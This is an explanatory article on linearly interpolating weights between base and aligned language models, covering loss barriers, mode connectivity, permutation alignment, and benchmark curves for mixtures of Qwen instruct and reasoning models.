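# When linear interpolation between base and aligned model weights breaks down

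## What is interpolation between a base and an aligned model, and what counts as a breakdown?

Linear interpolation between two neural networks mixes their weights in a fixed proportion to produce a third network. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a network computes from its input. With language models, the two networks are often a base model, which has learned to continue text, and an aligned model, which is the same network after further training to follow instructions, preferences or rules. Mixing them requires no data or further training. A single number, the interpolation coefficient λ, sets how much of the alignment training the mixture keeps. Often the mixture behaves roughly like a compromise between the two models, but sometimes it is worse than both, or its behaviour switches abruptly with a small change in λ.

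Model merging combines several models' weights without further training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) calls it a "mainstream component of LLM development" and cites Kimi k1.5, whose developers used it to transfer long step-by-step reasoning to a model that answers briefly. According to *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), merged models make up roughly 30% of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Many merges combine specialized models. It is also common to merge a fine-tuned model with its own base to recover skills lost in fine-tuning, though Crisostomi thinks researchers have studied this less systematically.

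### From base model to aligned model

A base model is the product of pretraining, which adjusts a network's weights to better predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, since both occur in its training text. Post-training is all the training that comes after. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning has the model generate its own answers and makes those that earn a high reward more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward usually comes from a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing the final number. In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and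 colleagues (2026) used SFT and RLVR on the same puzzles, including small Sudoku grids, with 256 worked solutions per puzzle type for SFT and 4,096 automatically checked problems per type for RLVR. Released aligned models have often gone through several such stages, and the line from base to aligned weights represents the combined change from all of them.

Post-training can damage abilities that nobody meant to change. All abilities share the same weights, but the training signal covers only what is in the examples or the reward, so a change that improves the trained behavior can harm other abilities unnoticed. This damage is usually called the alignment tax. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports an example using an add-on module trained on a reward for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Increasing the module's strength raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test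 of truthful answering, from 56 to 61, but lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 82.2 to 65.5. The same change lowered Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic score by only about two points, so the tax varies a good deal between models.

Alignment can also worsen calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) compared seven released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Calibration got much worse in all seven pairs, while accuracy went up in some and down in others. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.02 to 0.53.

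### The formula, and which line an experiment tests

Write θ for the full list of a model's weights. The mixture is

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_base + λθ_aligned,

which gives the base model at λ = 0 and the aligned model at λ = 1. A weight that is 0.50 in the base model and 0.54 in the aligned one becomes 0.51 at λ = 0.25. Collecting the terms in λ gives the same formula in another form:

θ(λ) = θ_base + λτ, where τ = θ_aligned − θ_base.

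The difference τ, called the task vector, is the whole change that post-training made to the weights. Interpolation applies only a fraction of that change. Setting λ above 1 is extrapolation, which can make the model much worse. When Hu and colleagues doubled the task vector of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as a minimum length, fell from 77.1 to 10.3.

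The line from a base model to its aligned version is a parent–child line, because one model was trained from the other. The parent can also be an SFT model, with the child produced from it by reinforcement learning. A sibling line joins two models trained separately from the same ancestor. The rewarded soups method mixes siblings trained on different rewards. Merging can also add several task vectors to a shared ancestor, θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …, to try to give one model the skills of many specialists.

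A single expression from Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, covers all these cases. Take an ancestor θ₀ and two models trained from it, with task vectors τ₁ and τ₂, and write the mixture as

θ₀ + ατ₁ + βτ₂.

Setting β = 0 and moving α from 0 to 1 traces a parent–child line. Requiring α + β = 1, with neither negative, traces the sibling line. The plain sum has α = β = 1 and lies on neither line. If the two task vectors are perpendicular and have the same length d, the midpoint of the sibling line is about 0.71d from the ancestor, while the plain sum is about 1.41d away, farther than either trained model.

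Results from interpolating between a base model and its aligned child may not carry over to combining separately trained models, so a reader has to know which of them an experiment tested. Two task vectors can cancel each other by pushing the same weight in opposite directions, which can't happen between parent and child because only one task vector is involved. Song and Zheng list four ways in which merging fails, but they discuss each for separately trained models, so the list may have little bearing on a base model and its own aligned child. Likewise, interpolating between parent and child without a breakdown isn't evidence that adding task vectors together will work.

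Early experiments with weight interpolation gave smooth results. In 2014, researchers found that the loss falls without significant bumps along the line from a network's initial weights to its trained ones. Rofin and colleagues later fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. Along the line between the two tuned models, the text stayed fluent while its sentiment shifted smoothly. Each model was trained for only a thousand steps at a very small learning rate, which is light by current standards.

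### The loss barrier

Loss is the number that training pushes down. For a language model it measures how poorly the model predicts each next token of some fixed text, averaged over the text, so lower is better. The loss barrier of a line is the most by which the loss on it exceeds the straight-line average of the losses at its ends:

barrier = max over λ of [ L(θ(λ)) − (1 − λ)L(θ_base) − λL(θ_aligned) ].

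Suppose that on a set of chat answers the base model has a loss of 2.0, the aligned model 1.0, and the model halfway between them 1.7. The average of the two endpoint losses is 1.5, so the halfway model exceeds it by 0.2. If no other point on the line exceeds its own weighted average by more, the barrier is 0.2. Two models with almost no barrier between them are called linearly mode connected.

Definitions of the barrier differ, and the differences matter when the two ends have unequal losses, as a base and an aligned model usually do. Crisostomi subtracts the mean of the two end losses and restricts the definition to ends that are about equally good. Without that restriction, the formula would give a barrier even if the loss changed in a straight line from one end to the other. In the example, the mean is 1.5 and the base model's loss is 2.0, so the barrier would be 0.5. Song and Zheng subtract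 the higher of the two end losses, here 2.0, so their barrier is positive only when some mixture is worse than both ends, and the example has none. If the halfway loss had been 2.6, the barrier would be 1.1 by the straight-line definition and 0.6 by Song and Zheng's, and both would indicate a breakdown.

The loss barrier along a line depends on the text used to measure the loss. The same mixtures can show a bump in loss on computer code and none on chat.

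### Four shapes of curve

Hu and colleagues increased λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for several released pairs, and the scores from two of those pairs show all the important patterns. Higher is better in every column. ToxiGen tests for toxic output, and a high score means a safer model.

| λ | Gemma-3-12B, IFEval | Gemma-3-12B, MMLU-Pro | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro |
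|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 19.4 | 42.4 | 43.2 | 29.4 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 22.0 | 43.0 | 43.2 | 31.1 | 44.0 |
| 0.2 | 26.4 | 44.0 | 43.2 | 23.1 | 44.8 |
| 0.3 | 34.8 | 44.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 | 45.0 |
| 0.4 | 41.4 | 44.2 | 43.3 | 27.0 | 45.2 |
| 0.5 | 46.4 | 44.0 | 43.3 | 50.1 | 45.5 |
| 0.6 | 49.2 | 43.8 | 45.9 | 32.7 | 45.6 |
| 0.7 | 55.5 | 43.2 | 54.6 | 34.0 | 45.8 |
| 0.8 | 67.7 | 42.2 | 58.1 | 36.4 | 45.7 |
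| 0.9 | 75.1 | 41.4 | 58.2 | 56.9 | 45.2 |
| 1 (aligned) | 77.1 | 39.8 | 86.4 | 71.4 | 43.1 |

Gemma's IFEval score is a smooth trade-off. It rises at every step, so the choice of λ sets a point between the two ends. But a smooth trade-off need not be linear. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), training against an automatic judge had lowered a model's scores by 24 to 38 points on four tests of finding an answer in a given passage. If the scores changed linearly, an equal mix of the model's weights and its parent's would recover half of that loss. It recovered 41% on average, with 66% on the English test and only 21% on one of the Indian-language tests.

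Gemma's MMLU-Pro score peaks at 44.2 when λ = 0.4, compared with 42.4 and 39.8 at the ends. The curve is not monotonic, but the unexpected result is an improvement. The peak is unlikely to be a chance measurement because the scores rise and fall gradually on either side of it. A plausible explanation is that the full step overshoots. Baumann and colleagues use a simple quadratic model of the loss to show that applying part of a task vector beats applying all of it whenever the full step goes past the lowest point along its direction.

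The ToxiGen score hardly moves up to λ = 0.5, reaches 58.2 at λ = 0.9 and then jumps to 86.4 at λ = 1, so about two thirds of the safety gain comes in that last step. Qwen2.5-7B makes a similar jump, from 58.1 to 82.8. Hu and colleagues do not say which interpolation method they used for this test. It was probably their default, spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead of a straight line and gave Gemma nearly the same scores as linear interpolation on the other tests. No point on the curve scores worse than the base model, so this is not a collapse, but anyone who chose λ = 0.9 by looking only at accuracy would miss most of the safety gain.

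Interpolation breaks down, in the strict sense, when a mixture performs worse than both endpoints. Baumann and colleagues found "severe performance barriers" between Qwen2.5 base models and the Qwen2.5-Coder models trained from them at pretraining scale. Qwen's IFEval scores also meet this definition, falling to 23.1 at λ = 0.2 and 27.0 at λ = 0.4, below the base model's 29.4. These scores do not show whether there is also a barrier in the loss.

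### When a score dips without a barrier

Loss is computed on fixed text from the probability the model gives each token, regardless of what the model would have written itself. Many benchmarks instead require the model to write an answer, which a program then looks for in the output. A mixture can fail because it reasons correctly but hits the length limit before stating a result, writes the right number in the wrong format, or starts repeating a sentence. One bad token early on can spoil a whole answer while barely changing the average loss over thousands of tokens.

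*QAM* (2026) shows how to separate such effects. It compares ways of averaging fifteen saved checkpoints of SmolLM3, a small open model. This is not interpolation between a base and an aligned model, but the effects can be separated in the same way there. With one averaging scheme, the model scored 30.6% on GSM8K under strict scoring, which requires the prescribed format, and 33.4% under flexible scoring, which is more lenient about where the number appears. With the scheme *QAM* proposes, it scored 43.2% and 43.4%. Format therefore explains less than three points of the strict-scoring gap of more than twelve. Looping may explain more, since 9.9% of outputs looped under the first scheme and 3.6% under the second.

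Interpolation can also cause problems when the two models are set up differently. In *MI-Distillation* (2026), mixtures of an instruction-following and a reasoning model gave longer answers and generally higher accuracy as λ rose, but not at every difficulty level. The paper attributes the exceptions to the two models expecting different prompt formats, chat templates (the fixed markers around each turn) and settings for encoding position in long texts.

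A score can also overstate a mixture's quality. Rofin and colleagues mixed the weights of two separately pretrained models and had a larger model rate how predictable the mixtures' output was. Every mixture that rated better than both original models also produced markedly more repetitive text than they did.

The zigzag in Qwen's IFEval column looks more like a scoring or set-up problem than a loss barrier. The score goes 31, 23, 43, 27, 50, 33 in successive steps, and it would be odd for the loss to rise and fall that often within half of the line. On MATH, where the prompt includes four worked examples, the same mixtures improve at every step up to λ = 0.9. When Hu and colleagues mixed the same two models along the arc, IFEval climbed without a dip from 31.6 at λ = 0.1 to 58.0 at λ = 0.8, even though the two sets of mixtures differ on MMLU-Pro by no more than a quarter of a point at any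 λ. IFEval prompts contain no examples to copy, so small differences in output format or in the evaluation set-up could matter more there. This is a guess, since Hu and colleagues give no cause and did not measure the loss. Measuring it on a fixed set of good answers at λ = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 would take little compute and would show whether there is a barrier.

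## Why does a straight line between two networks work at all?

Neural networks are nonlinear, so there is no obvious reason why averaging two good sets of weights should give another good set. The usual explanation is that the two networks lie in the same basin. If we picture the loss as height in a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight, a basin is a connected low region in which straight lines between good models stay low. If post-training moves a model only a short way inside its basin, every mixture of the old and new weights is in the basin too. The main experiments behind this explanation used image classifiers, and they are weaker evidence about language models than some later papers claim.

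### Bowls and bent valleys

The simplest basin is a bowl. Suppose the loss is a convex quadratic function with its lowest point at θ*:

L(θ) = c + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*),

where the matrix H holds the curvatures and the loss curves downward in no direction. Take two models θ₀ and θ₁ and write d = θ₁ − θ₀. Substituting the mixture θ(λ) into the formula gives

L(θ(λ)) = (1 − λ)L(θ₀) + λL(θ₁) − ½λ(1 − λ)dᵀHd.

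The first two terms are the straight-line average of the end losses. The last term subtracts a quantity that is never negative, because dᵀHd is the curvature along the line and a convex bowl never curves downward. So no mixture is worse than the average, however far apart the models are, and the barrier is zero on every line. If there is a barrier, the loss between the two ends is not a single convex bowl and must curve downward somewhere on the line.

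A line without a barrier can still have a bump. Suppose the loss at four evenly spaced points is 2.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.0. None of these losses is above the straight line between the two end losses, so there is no barrier, yet the loss rises from the second point to the third. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line. Here it is at least 0.2, because the third loss is 0.2 above the average of its two neighbors. The difference between the two measures matters for a base and an aligned model because their losses on chat text can be far apart.

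A network with only two weights is enough to show how a barrier arises. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and it should return the input unchanged. For an input of 1, the squared error is

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

Any pair with ab = 1 has zero loss. The table follows three straight lines from (1, 1) to other perfect solutions.

| Other end | Midpoint | ab at the midpoint | Loss at the midpoint |
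|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.833) | (1.1, 0.917) | 1.008 | 0.00007 |
| (4, 0.25) | (2.5, 0.625) | 1.563 | 0.32 |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The points (1, 1), (1.2, 0.833) and (4, 0.25) lie on the curve ab = 1, where the loss is zero. A straight line between any two of them cuts across the bend, where the loss is above zero. On the line from (1, 1) to (t, 1/t), the midpoint loss is (t − 1)⁴/16t², so doubling a small move makes the barrier roughly sixteen times higher. This is why the loss along a line can look flat after light training and have a large barrier after heavier training, even if the model never leaves the valley.

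No zero-loss curve connects (1, 1) to (−1, −1), because any path between them must pass through a = 0, where the loss is 1 whatever b is. A second hidden unit removes this obstacle. With L = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − 1)², a₂b₂ can rise to 1 as a₁b₁ falls to 0, a₁ and b₁ can change sign while their product is 0, and a₁b₁ can then rise again as a₂b₂ falls, all at zero loss. The straight line still passes through the point where every weight is zero and the loss is 1. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes the same contrast in general terms, citing a proof that the zero-loss solutions of sufficiently wide networks form one connected set and noting that the set can split in narrow networks.

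In 2018, two research groups connected independently trained image classifiers by curved paths of almost constant loss. A connected low-loss valley between two models is therefore only weak evidence that linear interpolation will work, because the valley must also be nearly straight between them.

### Two copies of a partly trained network

To test how early in training a network settles into a region where linear interpolation works, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained an image classifier for k steps and made two copies. They finished training each copy with a different random order of examples and different random alterations to the images, then measured the error rate at 30 points on the line between the finished copies. They counted the copies as connected if the highest error was less than two percentage points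 above the mean error of the two copies.

With k = 0, the copies started from identical random weights, yet the error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing. The only exception was LeNet, a very small network for recognizing handwritten digits. The barrier disappeared when the copies split later. ResNet-20, a small classifier, had to train for 2,000 of its 63,000 steps, or about 3%, before the split. ResNet-50, a much larger one trained on the ImageNet photo collection, had to complete 20% of its training.

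A late split also gives the copies less time to drift apart, which alone could have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues checked this on two of the networks by training the copies for a full-length run after the split, with the learning-rate schedule restarted. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so the state of the network at the split mattered more than the remaining training time, at least over this range.

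This is encouraging for language models, because alignment training starts after pretraining has finished. But the two copies differed only in randomness, while post-training changes the data, the objective and the training recipe. The lines also connected two networks trained from the same checkpoint, rather than a checkpoint and a network trained from it.

Two later papers repeated the design and measured more than the error. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) used ResNet-110 and again found lower loss along the line when the split came later, but the curvature of the loss still varied considerably from one end to the other. In *Flat oceans* (2026), siblings from a common checkpoint had low loss and low error all along the line, while their outputs differed appreciably. This is good for anyone who wants to use λ as a control, because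 changing λ would have no effect if a flat loss forced the function to stay the same.

### Fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested a case closer to what happens after pretraining. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify ImageNet photos and fine-tuned it on other photographs, clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays, with 50,000 training images of each kind. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on the same images from random weights. In each case they ran the training twice and measured performance along the straight line between the two resulting sets of weights.

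There was generally no barrier between two fine-tuned networks, and some mixtures did slightly better than both of them. There was a clear barrier between two networks trained from random weights, even if both runs started from the same random weights. On photographs, the fine-tuned networks ended 193 units apart in weight space, and the networks trained from random weights ended 815 apart. Distance doesn't explain everything, though, because on chest X-rays the distances were 200 and 255, and only the networks trained from random weights had a clear barrier.

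Neyshabur and colleagues also formally defined a "basin" as, roughly, a convex set in which the loss is nearly constant and just outside which it is higher. Convexity matters because the straight line between any two points of a convex set stays in the set. For the two networks fine-tuned on photographs, the test error along the segment averaged 21% and typically deviated from that average by less than half a percentage point. The error soon rose when the line continued beyond the two networks, which means they were close to the edge of their basin.

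Even networks fine-tuned on different kinds of images could share a basin. For example, mixtures of a clip-art network and a photo network performed better near the midpoint than the two networks' own results would suggest. This is the paper's strongest support for mixing models with different training. But it covers only image classifiers with the same architecture and the same pretrained starting point, and none of the lines starts at the pretrained network itself.

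### Why different random starts usually fail

Each hidden layer of a network computes a list of numbers, and the part that computes one of them is called a hidden unit. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. If we swap two units and reorder the next layer's weights to match, the network still computes exactly the same function. In matrix form, a permutation P replaces the layer's weights W with PW and the next layer's weights V with VPᵀ, and the two changes cancel.

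Two networks trained from different random weights may learn similar features but store them in different units, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated units. In the two-unit example from above, suppose one network uses only its first unit, with a₁ = b₁ = 1 and the other weights zero, and the other network uses only its second unit in the same way. Both have zero loss, but at the midpoint all four weights are 0.5, the output is 0.5 instead of 1, and the loss is 0.25. Swapping the units of one network before averaging would make the barrier zero.

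*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) made this practical with three methods. ResNet-50 has about 10 to the power 55,109 possible orderings, too many to try them all. The first method matches units that respond similarly to the same inputs. The second compares only the weights. It fixes the order in all layers but one, finds the best order for that layer, and moves through the layers until nothing changes, which usually takes between seconds and a few minutes. The third trains the permutation to lower the loss at the midpoint. It gave the best results by a fairly small margin, but needed much more compute.

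After alignment, very wide ResNets trained independently on CIFAR-10 had no barrier between them. On ImageNet, alignment reduced the barrier by 67%, and networks of ordinary width on CIFAR-10 still had a barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues also could not find a good alignment early in training, and they constructed a pair of solutions that no permutation can connect linearly. Ordinary training probably doesn't find such solutions, but their existence means that connectivity depends on which solutions training finds as well as on the architecture.

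*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) found that very wide networks can be averaged without permuting their neurons first. This counts against the earlier explanation that width helps because a wider network has more permutations to choose from. When independently trained ResNet-20s of 32 times the normal width were averaged, accuracy at the midpoint was 2.7 percentage points below the average of the two ends without alignment, and 5.1 points below with it. Results varied widely between repetitions, so this is poor evidence that alignment does harm, but alignment was clearly unnecessary for these networks.

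Ito and colleagues explain this by the way signals pass through the averaged network. In a wide network, the features of the two originals barely disturb each other. At the midpoint, the output of layer ℓ is approximately

(½)^ℓ × (output of the first network + output of the second network).

The averaged network therefore behaves like an ensemble of the two originals, but its output shrinks with every layer. The predicted class stays the same while the confidence falls, so the raw loss still has a barrier. Rescaling the output by a single number nearly removes it. The explanation also requires low-rank weight matrices, which have most of their effect in a few directions. When the experimenters trained with weaker weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the effect disappeared. All these tests used small image datasets, so they give little reason to expect that two separately pretrained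 language models could be averaged.

Transformers, the architecture of nearly all language models, have further symmetries. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) aligns models using these symmetries as well as by reordering units, but a barrier of about 0.4 remained between models trained on a collection of books. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* reports a barrier of about 0.05 with the same kind of alignment and a path of two straight segments that meet at a trained point. Alignment had evidently brought the models into a common valley, but the low-loss path through it was still curved.

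A base model and its aligned child don't have this problem, because the child inherits the order of its parent's units. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, checked that post-training preserves this order. In one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the base and instruct weights of the feed-forward part had a cosine similarity of about 1.000, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Randomly reordering the units of the base block left its function unchanged but reduced the similarity to 0.002. Git Re-Basin would therefore help little with a parent–child line, and if such a line has a barrier, scrambled units are an unlikely cause.

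### Does a shared ancestor guarantee a clear line?

Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, formalize the argument from ancestry. They mix an instruct model, which answers briefly, with a thinking model, which reasons at length first. Their Theorem 1, which they attribute to Neyshabur and colleagues, states that models fine-tuned from one pretrained network remain in its basin, even if their tasks and training settings differ. They derive from this that no significant barrier separates any two such models. By this argument, the line between the instruct and thinking models must be safe, because both come from the same base model.

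The 2020 paper contains no such theorem. Neyshabur and colleagues report an experiment with ResNet-50, and a result from a few fine-tuning runs does not establish the same result for every task, learning rate and length of training. In their derivation, Yang and colleagues describe a basin as a connected region of low loss, then assume that it is approximately convex near the models. Convexity rules out a barrier, so they have assumed most of what they set out to prove. Connectedness alone does not rule one out. In the two-weight example, (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) lie in a connected region of zero loss, but the loss at their midpoint is 0.32.

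Juneja and colleagues had already found a direct counterexample. They studied many copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned from identical pretrained weights with standard settings. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of a new output layer. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some models relied on shared words, so they wrongly accepted "the dog was scared by the cat" as following from "the dog scared the cat". Others took account of sentence structure.

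Lines between two models with the same habit had little or no barrier, while lines between models with different habits often had a large one. This held for the loss on ordinary test sentences, where the two kinds of model scored similarly. Longer training did not generally bring the groups together, and models well inside one group moved further into it. So a common ancestor, the same data and an ordinary training recipe do not together guarantee a line without a barrier. Differences in the random output layer may have contributed to the barriers, though, and a base model and its aligned child normally have no such difference. We can infer little from this result about how often parent–child lines fail.

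*AlphaWiSE* (2026) interpolates between image-and-text models. Its checkpoints share an ancestor, but the paper still treats the loss barrier between them as something to measure, which takes eleven evaluations of the loss.

What could a valid theorem say? Let D be the distance between two models, and suppose the loss never curves downward by more than M in any direction along the line. The calculation for the bowl, with curvature −M in place of H, then gives

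barrier ≤ MD²/8.

This holds for any two networks, related or not. Ancestry helps only indirectly, because a fine-tuned model starts at distance zero from its parent and light training keeps D small, but it doesn't limit D after many steps. Nobody has a useful value of M for a large language model, and Yang and colleagues don't provide a value for D or M. They prove that a transformer's internal activations change continuously with λ, but this is also true between two unrelated networks whose midpoint does no better than guessing. They also prove that accuracy rises steadily with λ, but only if the deviation from a straight line changes slowly enough, and whether it does is the question here.

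Their other evidence is that the instruct and thinking weights have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. For two weight vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a relative distance of √(2 × 0.01), or about 14%. Whether 14% is small enough for interpolation to work depends on the curvature of the loss, which cosine similarity does not measure.

Wang offers a partial check, reporting cosines of at least 0.99 for all the released base–instruct pairs in the main comparison. Wang also measured the loss on Wikipedia text while interpolating all the transformer blocks of five pairs. For four of them, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the loss changed steadily from one end to the other. The losses at the two ends differed by at most 0.09 nats, the usual unit of language-model loss, so any barrier on that text must be smaller than that. For Llama-3.2-1B, the loss rose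 to 2.68 nats above the instruct model's, so the right next token got, on average, about one fifteenth of the probability that the instruct model gave it. This pair's layers had cosines between 0.990 and 0.995.

The Llama-3.2-1B figure should be read with caution. It measures a rise above one end of the line, so it is not a barrier in the sense used here, and a base model is rarely that much worse on Wikipedia text than its instruct version. If the embedding and output layers kept their instruct weights, the far end of the line was a hybrid of the two models, which could account for much of the rise. The paper is also inconsistent, since its conclusion leaves loss measurements along the line to future work. The four smooth pairs support interpolation, but the fifth is a reason not to infer connectivity from cosine similarity. Qwen2.5-Coder, which has the severe barriers mentioned earlier,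 is a clearer example of interpolation failing despite shared ancestry.

The effect of moving a model's weights a given distance also depends on the direction. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in random directions. Scores on knowledge, arithmetic, coding and safety tests stayed the same up to some distance and then collapsed. This flat region was larger in larger models. In the worst direction they could find, even the smallest step they tried destroyed every ability they tested.

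Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. When Chen and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights toward a version that its developer had trained further on similar data, safety held up about as well as it did in a random direction. The safe region was narrower and its edge sharper when they moved toward a version trained for one pass on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. These flat regions appeared in tests that score each generated answer as right or wrong. Measures based on the probability of fixed text changed smoothly, so a benchmark score can stay flat while the loss is rising.

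## What do the curves look like between released instruct and reasoning models?

The most closely studied lines between released models join two versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 answers directly, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 first writes out its reasoning, closes it with a special marker and then answers. There is also a larger pair, with 30 billion parameters each. On these lines, λ = 0 is the instruct model and λ = 1 is the thinking model. Both ends have had heavy post-training, so these are sibling lines or close to it.

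Three research groups have interpolated between the 4B instruct and reasoning models, and none found a mixture that had lost its abilities. But the mixtures switch abruptly from one model's way of answering to the other's, and on one common test they do much worse than either model.

### Three stages

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, tested the mixtures on IFEval, AIME'25 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition) and GPQA-Diamond (198 hard multiple-choice science questions). They averaged over 64 attempts at each AIME problem and eight at each of the other questions. "Marker" in the table is the percentage of answers that contain the marker closing the reasoning, which they use to measure explicit reasoning.

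| λ | AIME'25 score | AIME'25 tokens | AIME'25 marker | IFEval score | IFEval tokens | IFEval marker | GPQA score | GPQA tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (instruct) | 46.6 | 15,097 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 1,174 | 0.0 | 41.3 | 570 |
| 0.2 | 52.2 | 16,794 | 0.0 | 79.7 | 4,933 | 0.0 | 48.9 | 1,107 |
| 0.4 | 55.8 | 12,448 | 1.4 | 70.2 | 6,492 | 1.6 | 61.3 | 5,634 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 11,189 | 59.6 | 68.8 | 2,932 | 69.9 | 64.5 | 7,548 |
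| 0.6 | 71.0 | 12,681 | 100.0 | 85.9 | 1,445 | 99.6 | 66.2 | 8,769 |
| 0.8 | 80.5 | 17,574 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 1,556 | 99.9 | 66.2 | 8,427 |
| 1 (thinking) | 80.4 | 22,813 | 99.9 | 86.6 | 2,091 | 100.0 | 65.8 | 9,114 |

Up to about λ = 0.4, the marker almost never appears, but the answers to GPQA questions become ten times longer. The share of AIME problems that the model solves at least once in 64 attempts rises from 76.7% to 90.0%, while its average score rises more slowly. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the share of answers containing the marker rises from almost none to almost all. The average AIME score jumps by 15 points, but the share of problems solved at least once stays at 90.0%, so the gain comes from solving the same problems more reliably. Beyond 0.6, the AIME answers keep getting longer, but the added length improves the score less and less. The mixture at λ = 0.8 matches the thinking model's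 AIME score with 23% fewer tokens.

### The dip in instruction following

The IFEval score falls from 83.5 to 68.8 at λ = 0.5, then recovers to 85.9 at λ = 0.6. This is a breakdown in the strict sense because the score drops well below both endpoints. Wu and colleagues attribute it to length, since some IFEval prompts limit how long the answer may be and the interpolated models exceed those limits. Length must be part of the cause, but it explains the scores poorly. At λ = 0.2, the answers are four times as long as the instruct model's, but the score has dropped by less than four points. From λ = 0.4 to 0.5, answer length falls by more than half, yet the score drops slightly.

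One of the published answers suggests a better explanation. The prompt asked the model to reply with one of three given phrases and nothing else. At λ = 0.4, the mixture wrote a paragraph of reasoning, then a stray marker meant for calling outside tools, and then a correct phrase. A scoring program can only discard the reasoning if it finds the right closing marker. Otherwise, it counts the reasoning as part of the answer, which then breaks the instruction. This is an inference, because Wu and colleagues do not describe how their scoring removes the reasoning. The example also means the marker percentage understates how much the mixtures reason before λ = 0.5.

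A rough calculation supports this. At λ = 0.5, 69.9% of the IFEval answers contain the marker. If those pass about 86% of the time, as answers do at λ = 0.6, the others must pass only about 29% of the time to give the overall score of 68.8. The mixture can still follow the instructions, since at least one of its eight answers passes for 93.0% of the prompts, compared with 89.5% for the instruct model. A search over twelve sampling settings changed the score at λ = 0.4 by at most 1.6 points, so an unlucky choice of settings doesn't explain the low score either.

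The effects of length and format are easier to tell apart in the 30B pair. Its IFEval score falls to a low of 78.8 at λ = 0.6, compared with 83.4 and 87.2 at the two ends. Answers at λ = 0.6 average 1,317 tokens, only slightly more than the thinking model's 1,224, so excess length can't explain much of the drop. But only 74.3% of those answers contain the marker. By λ = 0.8, nearly all answers contain it, and the score is 87.0.

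A loss barrier could explain the dip, since nobody has measured the loss on these lines. It seems unlikely, though, because the AIME and GPQA scores rise through the same interval, and a barrier high enough to lower IFEval by 15 points would probably hurt them too. *The Thinking Spectrum* (Lan, Zheng et al., 2025) found a similar dip in creative writing for the same models. It traced the dip mainly to answers that mixed the two formats, and human judges did not find the writing itself worse. Merging may also require protecting the format separately. *RAIN-Merging* (Huang et al., 2026) adds an instruction-tuned model's task vector to a reasoning model only after removing the part that would disturb the network's activity at the reasoning markers.

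Automatic scoring can also err in the other direction and make a broken model look safe, which matters more for alignment. In *ReasonAny* (2026), several merged reasoning models had attack success rates of 0.00 or 0.02 on HarmBench, a test of whether harmful requests succeed, while a merge that still worked had 0.08. The models with the lower rates had collapsed, and the classifier did not flag their incoherent or empty output as harmful. Safety curves along an interpolation line should therefore be plotted with ability curves.

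### Why behavior can switch without a barrier

What a model writes can change suddenly even when the model itself changes gradually. A language model gives each candidate for the next token a score and converts the scores to probabilities with an exponential formula. If one token's score rises steadily with λ relative to the others, its probability stays near zero, climbs over a short interval and then stays near one.

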